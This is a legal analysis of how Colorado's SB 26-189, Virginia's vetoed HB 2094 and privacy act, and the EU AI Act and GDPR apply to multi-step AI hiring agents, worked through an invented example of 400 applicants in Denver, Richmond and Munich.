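# Consequential decision laws and AI agents that act in many steps: Colorado, Virginia and the European Union

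## What these laws regulate and how an AI agent works

A consequential decision law places duties on firms that use software to help decide something important about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a flat, insurance cover or a public benefit. The duties depend on how the firm uses the software, so a firm may have several when a program ranks job applicants but none when the same program ranks documents for a librarian. Usually the firm has to tell people that it uses such a system, explain an unfavourable outcome, correct wrong data and offer some way to reach a human being. Colorado has enacted such a law. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union regulates much of the same activity through the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

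Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons to people they turn down, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's current law, lets a creditor reuse that federal notice if it also contains what Colorado requires. Recent lawmakers seem to have pictured a similar process, in which a system takes in a person's file and returns a score, and an employee reads the score and decides. Colorado's definition of the technology fits that process, because it lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores, with a catch-all for other information, all of which one party hands to another.

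An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. It may produce a score along the way, but it can also send messages, close files and book appointments, and it can do much of this before any employee reviews its work.

### Colorado

Colorado's first attempt was Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It required developers (firms that build, sell or substantially modify a system) and deployers (firms that use one) to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". Technology companies objected to the cost. In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026, according to StateScoop, a news site on state government technology. A working group that Polis set up then delivered a draft replacement in March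 2026.

The 2024 act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals that act and introduces a different scheme from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the new act narrower than the old one, and the text supports this. The new act drops the general duty of care against discrimination, although existing anti-discrimination law still applies in full to these decisions. Most of the remaining provisions concern information and appeal.

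The act applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that a firm uses to materially influence a consequential decision, which it calls "covered ADMT". The decision must fall in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A developer must give its customers documentation on intended uses, known limits and training data. A deployer must post a notice that it uses such a system. If the decision leads to an "adverse outcome" for a person, which includes materially worse terms as well as refusal, the deployer must send her a plain-language explanation of the decision and the system's role in it within thirty days. She can then ask how to correct wrong data and request human review, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers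 and deployers must keep records for three years.

Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's act applies to businesses of every size and to nonprofits, whereas California's rules on the same subject, which also start on 1 January 2027, exempt firms below certain thresholds. Colorado does make exceptions by sector. Most organizations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt from the main duties, and insurers already subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant. Neither exception covers hiring, so a hospital that screens nurses with software has the same duties as a retailer that screens cashiers.

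Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, although they keep any existing claims under discrimination or consumer law. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, he must first send a notice and give the firm sixty days to fix it, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Department of Law would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that staffing, the department will probably bring few cases, and much will depend on the rules it issues in advance.

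The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the account that follows an adverse outcome and on the rights to correction and review. It also permits him to define "materially influence" by rule, which he has chosen to do. According to the attorney general's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Department of Law took informal comments until 13 July and filed a first draft on 11 August. It promised a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October, less than three weeks before the hearing that its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had set for 26 October. The department appears not to have published final rules by late November.

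At the hearing stage, business groups in technology, banking and other industries pressed for more time to comply with the draft rules and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC, whose counsel Kara Williams testified, argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

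In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked that duties under the rules begin no sooner than twelve months after final publication. The department kept the January date. In its cover letter, it offered only an assurance that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw objected that this statement is not binding and that the letter gives no examples of egregious violations. He has a point, especially since Attorney General Phil Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027 and his successor will decide how far to honor the assurance.

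A court order gives firms stronger protection, at least for a while. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a running record of the case, lists six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The parties then agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge approved it three days later.

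The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Attorney General Weiser from even investigating any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law while the case proceeds. The order also covers any law passed in the same legislative session to replace the 2024 act, and Senate Bill 26-189 fits that description. Its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. Because only the attorney general can enforce the new act's duties, no one can enforce them against violations the order covers.

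xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of rules to file its request. If the department adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January, the request falls due on 29 January. The judge will then need time to hear both sides, and the 14 days run only from his ruling. The order therefore probably shields conduct well into 2027, and it does more than postpone enforcement: read literally, it puts violations from that period out of the attorney general's reach for good. Firms still have a legal duty to comply from 1 January.

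The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, updated on 16 November, shows no such request, and its last entry is a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. xAI may also need to file a new complaint, because the legislature has repealed the duty of care and the exemption for efforts to increase diversity that xAI challenged in the old one. xAI could perhaps extend its free speech claim to the new disclosure duties, but it has much less left to challenge on equal protection grounds.

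### Virginia

Virginia nearly enacted a law modeled on Colorado's first act. House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, passed both chambers in February 2025 and would have taken effect on 1 July 2026. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that a rigid framework was a poor fit for a fast-moving industry and would most burden small firms without legal departments, and that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. Youngkin left office in January 2026, so any revived bill would go to his successor, Abigail Spanberger.

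The veto leaves the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act (VCDPA), a general privacy statute in force since 1 January 2023. It gives residents a right to opt out of profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, where a firm uses the profile for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The act's coverage of consequential decisions has large gaps. It does not count people acting in an employment context as consumers, and it separately exempts data that employers collect from job applicants. It also exempts banks and other institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A tenant whom a large landlord screens by software may therefore have a right to opt out, but a bank borrower or job applicant does not. Job applicants have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, which can address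 a biased outcome but gives them no right to notice or human review.

### The European Union

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, works more like product safety law. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, mostly those whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as examples, and the list also includes evaluating eligibility for public benefits. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must manage risks, check its data, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it in use.

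These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but do not yet apply. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before firms had to comply. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates publication to 24 July and entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

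The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both dates and notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period in Article 111. Under that article, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model, which vendors do often, counts as such a change.

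The amendments do not change the Act's structure. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. ComplexDiscovery notes that, despite the delay, the general application date remained 2 August 2026 and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, kept its enforcement role.

For now, the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, matters more to an employer in Munich than the AI Act does. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made without meaningful human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person obtain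 human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a decision the right covers. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to reword Article 22, but in a regulation separate from the July amendments to the AI Act, which left the article unchanged.

### How an agent works

An AI agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with an ordinary program that turns some of that text into action. The program gives the model a goal, the material so far and a list of tools with a description of each. A hiring agent's tools might search the applicant database, send a message, change a file's status, request a test score or add a calendar entry. When the model writes a request in the right format, the program carries it out. Each such request to other software is called a tool call. The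 program adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps.

For example, an applicant's CV might have no end date for her last job. The model reads the file and requests a message to her asking for the date. The program sends the message and returns the result to the model, which then requests a reminder in 48 hours. After 48 hours, the program runs the model again with the information that she hasn't replied, and the model requests a change of status from "open" to "closed". She hadn't replied because she was on holiday. Her application has ended after three tool calls, and the system never produced an assessment of whether she could do the job.

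No one needs to have programmed that path in advance. An older recruiting system might also close incomplete files, but only because someone had programmed that rule and could point to it. An agent can take the same step because its model generated it as a sensible next action, given the goal and the results so far. With another applicant, it might infer the missing date from the rest of the CV and continue. It might also treat the same file differently on a second run, because language models' output usually involves some chance. Some tools belong to other companies, and a tool can contain its own AI model. The chain is the whole sequence from the task to the outcome for a person.

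A conventional screening tool given 400 applications returns 400 scores, and a recruiter opens a ranked list. She may never scroll past the first page, but she could look at the applicant ranked 300th. When an agent works through a chain of steps, each step determines which files reach the next, so that applicant may never appear on any screen unless somebody searches for her. Lawmakers wrote into these statutes the question of how much the output counted when a person decided. That question assumes that the person had the applicant's file in front of them.

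### One employer, three cities

In an invented example, one employer runs the same hiring agent in Denver, Richmond and Munich. In each city, the employer advertises a post with five openings and receives 400 applications. The agent messages 150 applicants for missing details and closes the files of the 110 who don't reply within 48 hours. It sends 90 of the remaining 290 to an assessment tool that an outside company runs, and the other 200 wait until the post closes. The agent then offers interview slots to 40 of the 90. A recruiter sees those 40 and hires 5.

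| What happens to the application | People | Status in the employer's system | Does a human see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply within 48 hours | 110 | Closed as incomplete | No |
| Never sent for assessment | 200 | Waiting, until the post closes | No |
| Assessed, no interview slot | 50 | Assessment complete | No |
| Interview slot, not hired | 35 | Interviewed | Yes |
| Interview slot, hired | 5 | Hired | Yes |

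Of the 400 applicants, 360 never reach a human, and none of those 360 has a file marked "rejected". The recruiter can truthfully state that she considered every candidate put before her and turned down 35. The agent took no action on the largest group, the 200, who lost their chance because it acted on other people's files until no openings remained. The 110 met a time limit that the employer may have written into the agent's instructions or the model may have picked, and these applicants can't tell which. The 50 have a score from a company they may never have heard of.

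Applicants' rights can depend on when each law takes effect. Suppose that the employer advertises in all three cities on 7 December 2026 and closes the post on 15 January 2027. Colorado's act applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January. If the agent closes the 110 incomplete Denver files before Christmas, those applicants have no claim to a notice or a review under the act. The 200 who are still waiting on 15 January might have one if what happened to them that day was a decision. The attorney general could not pursue either case while the court order stands. In Richmond the dates make no difference, because the privacy act does not cover job applicants. In Munich the GDPR applies to all 400 files from the first day, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a hiring round like this one until 2 December 2027.

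## Which acts count as a covered decision

The recruiter in the invented example clearly makes a hiring decision when she interviews a candidate and turns him down. It is less clear whether anyone makes one about the 360 applicants she never sees. Their rights depend on whether closing a file or leaving it pending counts as a decision, and the laws in the three cities differ on this.

| Law | What has to happen | Fields | Job applicants |
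|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to access, eligibility, selection or pay, or to terms that could shut the person out | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, essential government services and benefits | Included |
| Virginia, HB 2094 (vetoed) | A decision with a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect" on whether a person gets a service | Parole and release, education, employment, finance, health care, housing, insurance, marital status, legal services | Disputed |
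| Virginia, VCDPA | A decision by the firm that results in its providing or denying a service | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care, basic necessities | Left out |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | No decision needed: the provider intends the system for a listed use | Eight areas, including education, employment and essential services | Included |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Any | Included |

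### Decisions, determinations and actions

For agents, the most important word in Colorado's definition is "action". An agent can close a job applicant's file without determining anything about her. Under a statute limited to decisions, the employer could argue that no person or machine ever weighed her application, so nobody decided it. That argument would help the employer little in Colorado, because this part of the test requires only that the software did something about a particular person and that the act relates to her access to a job or her selection for it. California's rules, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, cover only the "provision or denial" of a service, and that phrase is harder to apply to a file that nobody has formally rejected.

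The seven fields have limits. Employment counts only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so an agent that picks freelance couriers probably falls outside the act. Housing means the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado. Insurance includes handling claims, and public benefits include renewals. Firms and agencies might well give the paperwork for both to an agent.

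A person gets an explanation and a chance of review only if the consequential decision results in an "adverse outcome". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as a decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" access, eligibility, selection or pay. The definition also covers decisions that set materially worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to limit or effectively deny access. It does not include the words "determination" and "action". *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the March draft from the AI Policy Working Group that Polis set up, used "decision outcome" instead of "decision", which fits a closed file more easily. An employer could therefore argue that closing a file is an action, and so a consequential decision, but not a "decision that denies" anything.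 The argument is weak because the duty to explain follows a consequential decision, a term that already includes actions, and lawmakers had little reason to include actions there and then exclude them from adverse outcomes.

The attorney general's staff also seem to have read the act broadly. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives sample notices for adverse outcomes. In one, a bank has closed a checking account, and in another it has sent a credit card debt to collections. A third goes to a student who hoped for full tuition, room and board but received half her tuition. An agent could carry out either of the bank's acts with a single tool call.

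The final rules may differ. Staney (2026) reports in a recruiting newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, that the attorney general adopted them on 19 November. If so, xAI has 28 days, until 17 December, to request an injunction.

### Colorado's exclusions

The act lists nine kinds of activity that are not consequential decisions, and several of them cover an office agent's routine tasks. The broadest covers "low-stakes or routine decisions, actions, and business processes", including scheduling, routing, triage and workflow management. This exclusion applies only if the activity does not materially influence eligibility, selection, denial, pay, pricing or access.

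The exclusion for routine scheduling does not cover the agent's offers of interview slots, because the agent had only 40 slots for the 90 assessed applicants. Each time it filled a slot, it was also deciding who would get an interview at all. If it had had 90 slots, it would have been deciding only when each applicant came in, and the exclusion would have applied.

Administrative routing has the same difficulty. Sending files to an outside assessment tool is routing in the ordinary sense. If the other 200 files had followed a day later, the agent would have changed only the order, but they were never sent.

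Customer service triage can end an application when a deadline is running. Suppose one of the 110 does write back within 48 hours, but only to ask whether an approximate date will do. The agent sorts her message into a queue for general questions, where it sits until her time is up and her file is closed. Most firms would call that triage, even though it ended her application. Workflow management covers reminders and status changes, so it arguably includes closing a stale file. But closing the file also ended her chance of selection, and the exclusion doesn't apply to an act with that effect.

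When an employer's agent only communicates a decision, that act is less likely to count as a covered decision, because a rejection message usually doesn't change the outcome. But an agent could tell an applicant that the post is filled while openings remain, and she may then give up. That message would not be communicating any earlier decision.

A separate exclusion applies to technology that summarizes, organizes or presents information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the result. A neutral summary of each of the 40 interviewees might qualify. The exclusion doesn't cover the other 360, because no human reviewed anything about them.

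The act excludes narrow procedural tasks that neither generate a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence a consequential decision or the process leading to it. Checking whether a CV has an end date for the last job is such a task, at least if the agent only records that the date is missing. The AI Policy Working Group's draft denied the exclusion to any task that contributed to a decision, which would have included the date check. Lawmakers changed the test to material influence, so the enacted version excludes more small steps.

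The exclusion for routine activities changed in a similar way. In the March draft, it did not apply to an activity that would "materially affect" someone's selection. The enacted text uses "materially influence" instead, a term defined by reference to the outcome of a consequential decision. This makes the test circular, because whether closing a file is a consequential decision depends on whether it materially influences selection, which assumes a consequential decision already exists. A court would probably avoid this circularity by treating the employer's choice of whom to hire as the decision and asking whether closing the file affected it.

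Routine academic administration is also excluded on condition that it has no material influence. The remaining five exclusions carry no such condition:

- advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation
- spreadsheets that need manual human analysis and use no machine learning
- cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability and money-laundering controls
- sanctions compliance
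- fraud prevention, including identity verification

The unconditional exclusions could matter more for agents than the conditional ones. If an agent closes a rental application because the applicant's photo failed an identity check, the landlord can invoke the fraud exclusion even though that step ended her chances. A narrower reading is possible because the clause ends with "controls required under state or federal law", which may limit the whole list. The search exclusion has no such ending, so an employer could rely on it when an agent searches a database of past candidates and invites 30 of them to apply, even though the others never hear of the job. The EU, by contrast, put targeted job advertisements on its high-risk list.

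### One step or the whole chain

Most of the agent's steps can pass as office work individually, but together they removed 360 people. Whether the agent made a covered decision therefore depends largely on whether the legal test applies to each step or to the whole chain.

Colorado's text supports treating each step as a separate decision, but it also supports treating the steps as parts of one larger decision. The word "action" and the exclusions for tasks and functions suggest that a single step can be a consequential decision. But the exclusion for procedural tasks refers to a "consequential decision process", and the act's definition of material influence includes "constraining" how a decision is made. Both phrases imply a larger decision that earlier steps contribute to.

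Either approach causes problems when applied strictly. If every step counts separately, each of the 50 applicants received a favorable decision when the agent sent her file for assessment and an unfavorable one when it gave out the slots. The employer would have to decide which of thousands of tool calls need a notice, and it could split the work into steps small enough to look routine. If only the completed chain counts, the employer has decided nothing about the 110 until it finishes hiring, weeks after the agent closed their files.

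The department's August draft suggests a more workable unit, the point at which a person is removed from consideration. In one example, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer must give the other 77 information about an adverse outcome, even though it has not yet hired anyone, and may include that information in a federal credit-report notice. A sample notice states that an applicant was "removed from an employment applicant pool pre-interview due to incomplete information" and lists what she would need to supply.

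These examples have limited authority, because no rule can extend the statute. The Colorado Department of Law called its sector examples illustrative and left deployers to work out when they owe a notice. Still, treating a person's exit from the process as the decision fits the statute, because an adverse outcome is a loss of access or selection. It also means a deployer gains nothing by splitting the work into steps, since every earlier step can count as an influence on that exit.

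If the agent closed the 110 Denver applicants' files before Christmas, the choice of unit also determines whether the act protects them. It does only if the decision counts as made on 15 January, when the employer finishes selecting.

### The three groups in Denver

The 50 people who were assessed but not invited have the strongest case. The agent had scores for 90 people and chose 40 of them to offer slots to, which meant not choosing the other 50. The definition covers "selection for" employment, and the 77 applicants in the department's example are in almost the same position. Both points weaken the employer's best reply, which is that not sending an invitation is an omission and that the employer never withdrew anyone from consideration.

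The 110 applicants have a slightly weaker case. The agent took a definite action on each file that ended the application, which supports them. But the employer can respond that they left their applications incomplete, that the same deadline applied to everyone, and that removing inactive files from a list is ordinary workflow management.

Who set the deadline could also matter. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that tools applying "if-then" cutoff rules set by people are not covered ADMT, because they exercise no discretion. If the department agreed, an employer would have a defense if it wrote the 48-hour limit into the agent's instructions, but not if the model picked the limit. But the August draft required firms to disclose automatic-denial factors such as a credit score of 580, which makes sense only if the act can cover a decision based on a fixed cutoff.

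The 200 applicants are the hardest case, because the agent never did anything to their files. Their best argument is that it made a decision about them when it picked 90 of the 290 remaining applications. If it read all 290 and sent the most promising for assessment, it judged the other 200 less promising, and that judgment is a determination about each of them. If it took the first 90 to arrive, its choice was more about the order of the queue than about any applicant, and the exclusion for administrative routing becomes much more plausible. When the employer closes the post on 15 January, it ends the 200 applications, but this looks more like a decision about the post than one "made about a consumer", as the definition requires.

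The text gives little support for treating delay alone as a covered decision. The word "delay" appears in the part of the definition on prices and other terms but not in the part on access and selection. A long enough delay can still affect access, as it does for a job with five openings, which may be filled in the meantime.

US credit law deals more directly with a failure to respond. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has thirty days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant what action it has taken. If the application is incomplete, the lender must either give notice of its action or write to say what is missing and set a reasonable deadline. Failing to respond is therefore itself a violation. Colorado's thirty days run from "making the decision", so the period never begins if the deployer doesn't make one. An employer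 that wanted to send fewer notices could tell its agent to leave weak applications open instead of closing them.

### The same groups in Richmond

It is unclear whether Virginia's vetoed bill would have protected job applicants. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions. But it also required the decision to affect a "consumer", a term that excluded people acting "in a commercial or employment context".

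Law firms disagreed about whether the Virginia bill covered hiring. Ogletree thought it potentially did, because the list of covered decisions included employment. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* read the exclusion literally and concluded that the bill would not apply to residents acting in an employment context. Ogletree's reading seems slightly better. Courts try to read a statute so that every phrase has an effect, and "access to employment" has almost none if applicants are excluded. A job applicant is also arguably acting for herself, since she has no employer yet. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will settle the question.

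If applicants did count, the 50 and the 110 would probably have been covered. Virginia's bill applied to any decision with a significant "effect on" the provision or denial of employment, wording broad enough to include a step well before the final choice. But it had no equivalent of Colorado's "action", so an employer could more easily have argued that closing an incomplete file decides nothing. The 200 would have faced the same problem as in Denver, with less statutory text to support coverage.

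The bill's exemptions also covered more agents than Colorado's. The bill exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. Unlike Colorado's version, this exemption still applied when the task materially influenced the outcome. A vendor could have sold a separate intake agent for chasing missing details and described it as preparatory, even if that agent ended 110 applications a week.

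The list of fields included parole and probation but not public benefits. The definition of "person" left out government bodies, so a parole board could not have been a deployer, and the entry on parole would have covered private contractors at most.

The VCDPA also lists employment opportunities, but it does not protect the 360 applicants because a separate provision exempts applicants' data. The vetoed bill left it unclear whether applicants were covered.

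The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act (VCDPA) matters if a large Richmond landlord runs an AI agent on 400 rental applications. It covers a decision by the "controller", the firm that determines why and how to process the data, if the decision results in that firm providing or denying housing. If the agent closed an applicant's file, the landlord will argue that it didn't deny her housing because she never finished applying. She can reply that closing the file was a denial in practice, because it left her with no flat and no live application.

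The right to opt out is somewhat wider than that definition suggests. It applies to profiling "in furtherance of" such a decision, so a tenant score counts even if the decision comes several steps later. A check for a missing date probably doesn't count, because it doesn't evaluate anything about the person.

### The same groups in Munich

The AI Act avoids most of these difficulties by regulating systems according to their use. Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates. An agent that reduces 400 applications to 40 fits that description. Once the duties begin, they will apply to the system whichever of the three groups an applicant is in. They do not depend on identifying the moment of decision, which matters mainly when a person asks the deployer to explain an outcome.

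The EU's list is narrower than Colorado's in other fields. It covers credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not mention private tenancies or car insurance, so the Richmond landlord's agent would not be covered if it were used in Munich, unless it also assessed creditworthiness.

The employer's best argument relies on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that ranks candidates for assessment almost certainly does. A separate intake agent that only asks for missing dates may not profile anyone, and its provider could try the same defense as in Virginia. The provider would still have to explain why a tool that closes 110 applications poses no significant risk to the applicants.

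Article 22 of the GDPR also raises the question of what counts as a decision. It doesn't define the word, but the preamble says a decision "may include a measure", which broadens the term somewhat, as "action" does in Colorado's law. Closing a file clearly counts as a measure. The effect also looks serious enough, since guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat denying someone an employment opportunity as a similarly significant effect. The employer can respond that the preamble describes measures "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and that noticing a missing date doesn't evaluate any. That response helps with the 110 but not with the 50, whom the agent passed over after assessing their suitability.

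European law is also more willing to treat an early step in a chain as a decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, the agent's choice of 90 files could be a decision about the 200 as well, if the agent judged them rather than just working through the queue. An applicant among the 200 would need to find out which it did. The GDPR gives her a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but that right is clearest where Article 22 already applies, and she needs the information to show that it does.

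## When an agent counts as covered technology

When an agent closes an applicant's file, the applicant has rights under these laws only if the agent is also the kind of technology they regulate. In Colorado, that depends mainly on how a firm uses the system, so the act can cover an assistant in one use and not in another. Under Virginia's vetoed bill and the EU's high-risk rules, it depends on what somebody made or sold the system to do. Both approaches give the same answer for a scoring tool sold to recruiters. They give different answers for a general-purpose agent, which its maker sells for all kinds of office work and which gets its specific task from an employee's typed instruction.

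| Law | What brings a system in | Whose use or purpose counts | General assistant told to "sort these applicants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person, with material influence on a consequential decision | The deployer's use | Probably covered |
| Virginia, HB 2094 (vetoed) | A system "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one | Unclear, probably the developer's purpose | Probably not covered |
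| EU AI Act, high-risk class | An intended purpose on the Annex III list | The provider's purpose, judged from its documents and marketing | Depends on how the provider presents it |

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, so in Munich the type of technology matters only under the AI Act.

### Whether a tool call is output

The Colorado General Assembly defined ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that someone then uses "to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination concerning an individual". Technology that only assists a person can therefore be ADMT in Colorado. California's regulations cover only technology that substantially or completely replaces human decision-making, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog.

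A hiring agent processes personal data. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law borrowed the state privacy act's definition of "process", and that definition includes modifying and deleting data. An agent therefore processes an applicant's data when it changes her status from "open" to "closed".

"Output" is harder to interpret, because neither the act nor the draft's list of defined terms explains it. A person can read and weigh all of the statute's examples, such as rankings and scores, whereas a tool call is an instruction to another program. An employer could argue that when the agent closed the 110 incomplete files, it acted but generated no information for anyone to use in a decision. The employer could add that lawmakers included "action" in the definition of a consequential decision but left it out of the definition of ADMT.

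A model's request to close a file is output in any normal sense of the word, because it is text that identifies the applicant and gives her new status. The program that carries out the request uses that text to settle her application with no person in between. If a person had to read the output first, lawmakers would have needed only "guide" and "assist", not "make".

The agent's messages to 150 applicants fit the definition less well. They are output too, but the agent uses the lack of a reply, not the message, to decide. A separate program that only sent such messages might therefore not be ADMT. But the definition applies to the technology as a whole, so one qualifying output is enough, and the hiring agent's choice of 40 people from 90 scores easily qualifies.

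The act also lists fourteen technologies that are not ADMT, including databases, data storage, networking and calculators. An applicant database remains excluded when an agent updates it, but using the database doesn't exclude the agent. Two further exclusions matter more for agents because they describe tasks that agents often perform.

### Tools that summarize, draft or route

The first exclusion applies to a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Unlike the similar exclusion in the definition of a consequential decision, it has no condition about scores or other inferences that influence the result. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law reasoned that the output of such a tool can't "materially influence" a decision, because only ADMT output can. A recruiter's summarizing tool can therefore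 fall outside the act even if its summaries shape whom she hires, as long as she uses it for nothing else.

It is hard to tell when a tool is doing more than summarizing. "Twelve years as a ward nurse, two at the current hospital" condenses a CV, while "Experienced but likely to leave soon" adds a judgment about the applicant. The department's notice proposes defining "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", which would cover the second example. But the department wrote that definition for the test of influence, which applies only to tools that are not already excluded. An applicant would have to argue that a tool which characterizes people is not being used "solely" to summarize.

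The March draft of this exclusion (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026) did not include the words "by an individual". Their addition limits how far an agent can benefit from the exclusion. If the hiring agent asks a summarizing tool to condense the 290 remaining applications and picks 90 based on the summaries, the agent has used the tool and no human has reviewed the summaries. The employer could respond that the recruiter started the agent and so used every tool it called. That would answer the point about the individual but not the one about human review. The same problem arises when the agent sends the 90 files to the outside assessment tool, because they go to software.

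The exclusion ends with the odd phrase "human review of administrative processing". Lawmakers may have meant "human review or administrative processing", which reads more naturally but would also exempt tools whose work no person sees. The department kept "of" in its notice, so the narrower wording applies for now.

The word "solely" also favors firms that use several narrow tools over firms that use one agent. If the recruiter reads summaries of the 40 interviewees from a separate program, that program probably qualifies for the exclusion. If the agent that chose the 40 also writes the summaries, it probably doesn't qualify, because the employer also uses it for selection.

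### A recruiter and a general assistant

Suppose a different recruiter in Denver has no hiring agent, only a general assistant that her company licenses for email and documents. She uploads 400 applications and types "sort these applicants". The assistant classifies the applicants as strong, possible or weak, and she uses these classifications to decide whom to interview, choosing people from the strong group.

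The vendor could try to rely on the second exclusion, which covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. It applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using the content it generates in such a decision.

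Lawmakers seem to have had public chatbots in mind. The March draft covered technology that communicates "in natural language", and the enacted text added "with consumers". The recruiter's assistant communicates with her, and the applicants never see it. The vendor's only reply is that the act counts employees as consumers and the recruiter is an employee. A court would probably reject this argument, because lawmakers included employees to give them rights when a firm decides something about them, and no one is deciding anything about the recruiter.

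If the assistant did meet that first requirement, the recruiter's prompt would probably still take it outside the exclusion. The March draft required only that the technology not be "intended" for a consequential decision, and the enacted version says "intended by a person". That person does not have to be the vendor. When the recruiter asks the assistant to sort the applicants, she intends to use the answer to select people. The vendor could argue that the condition describes a product, not a single use of it, since firms advertise, market and contract for products before anyone types a prompt. But on that reading, it is hard to explain why the words "by a person" were added.

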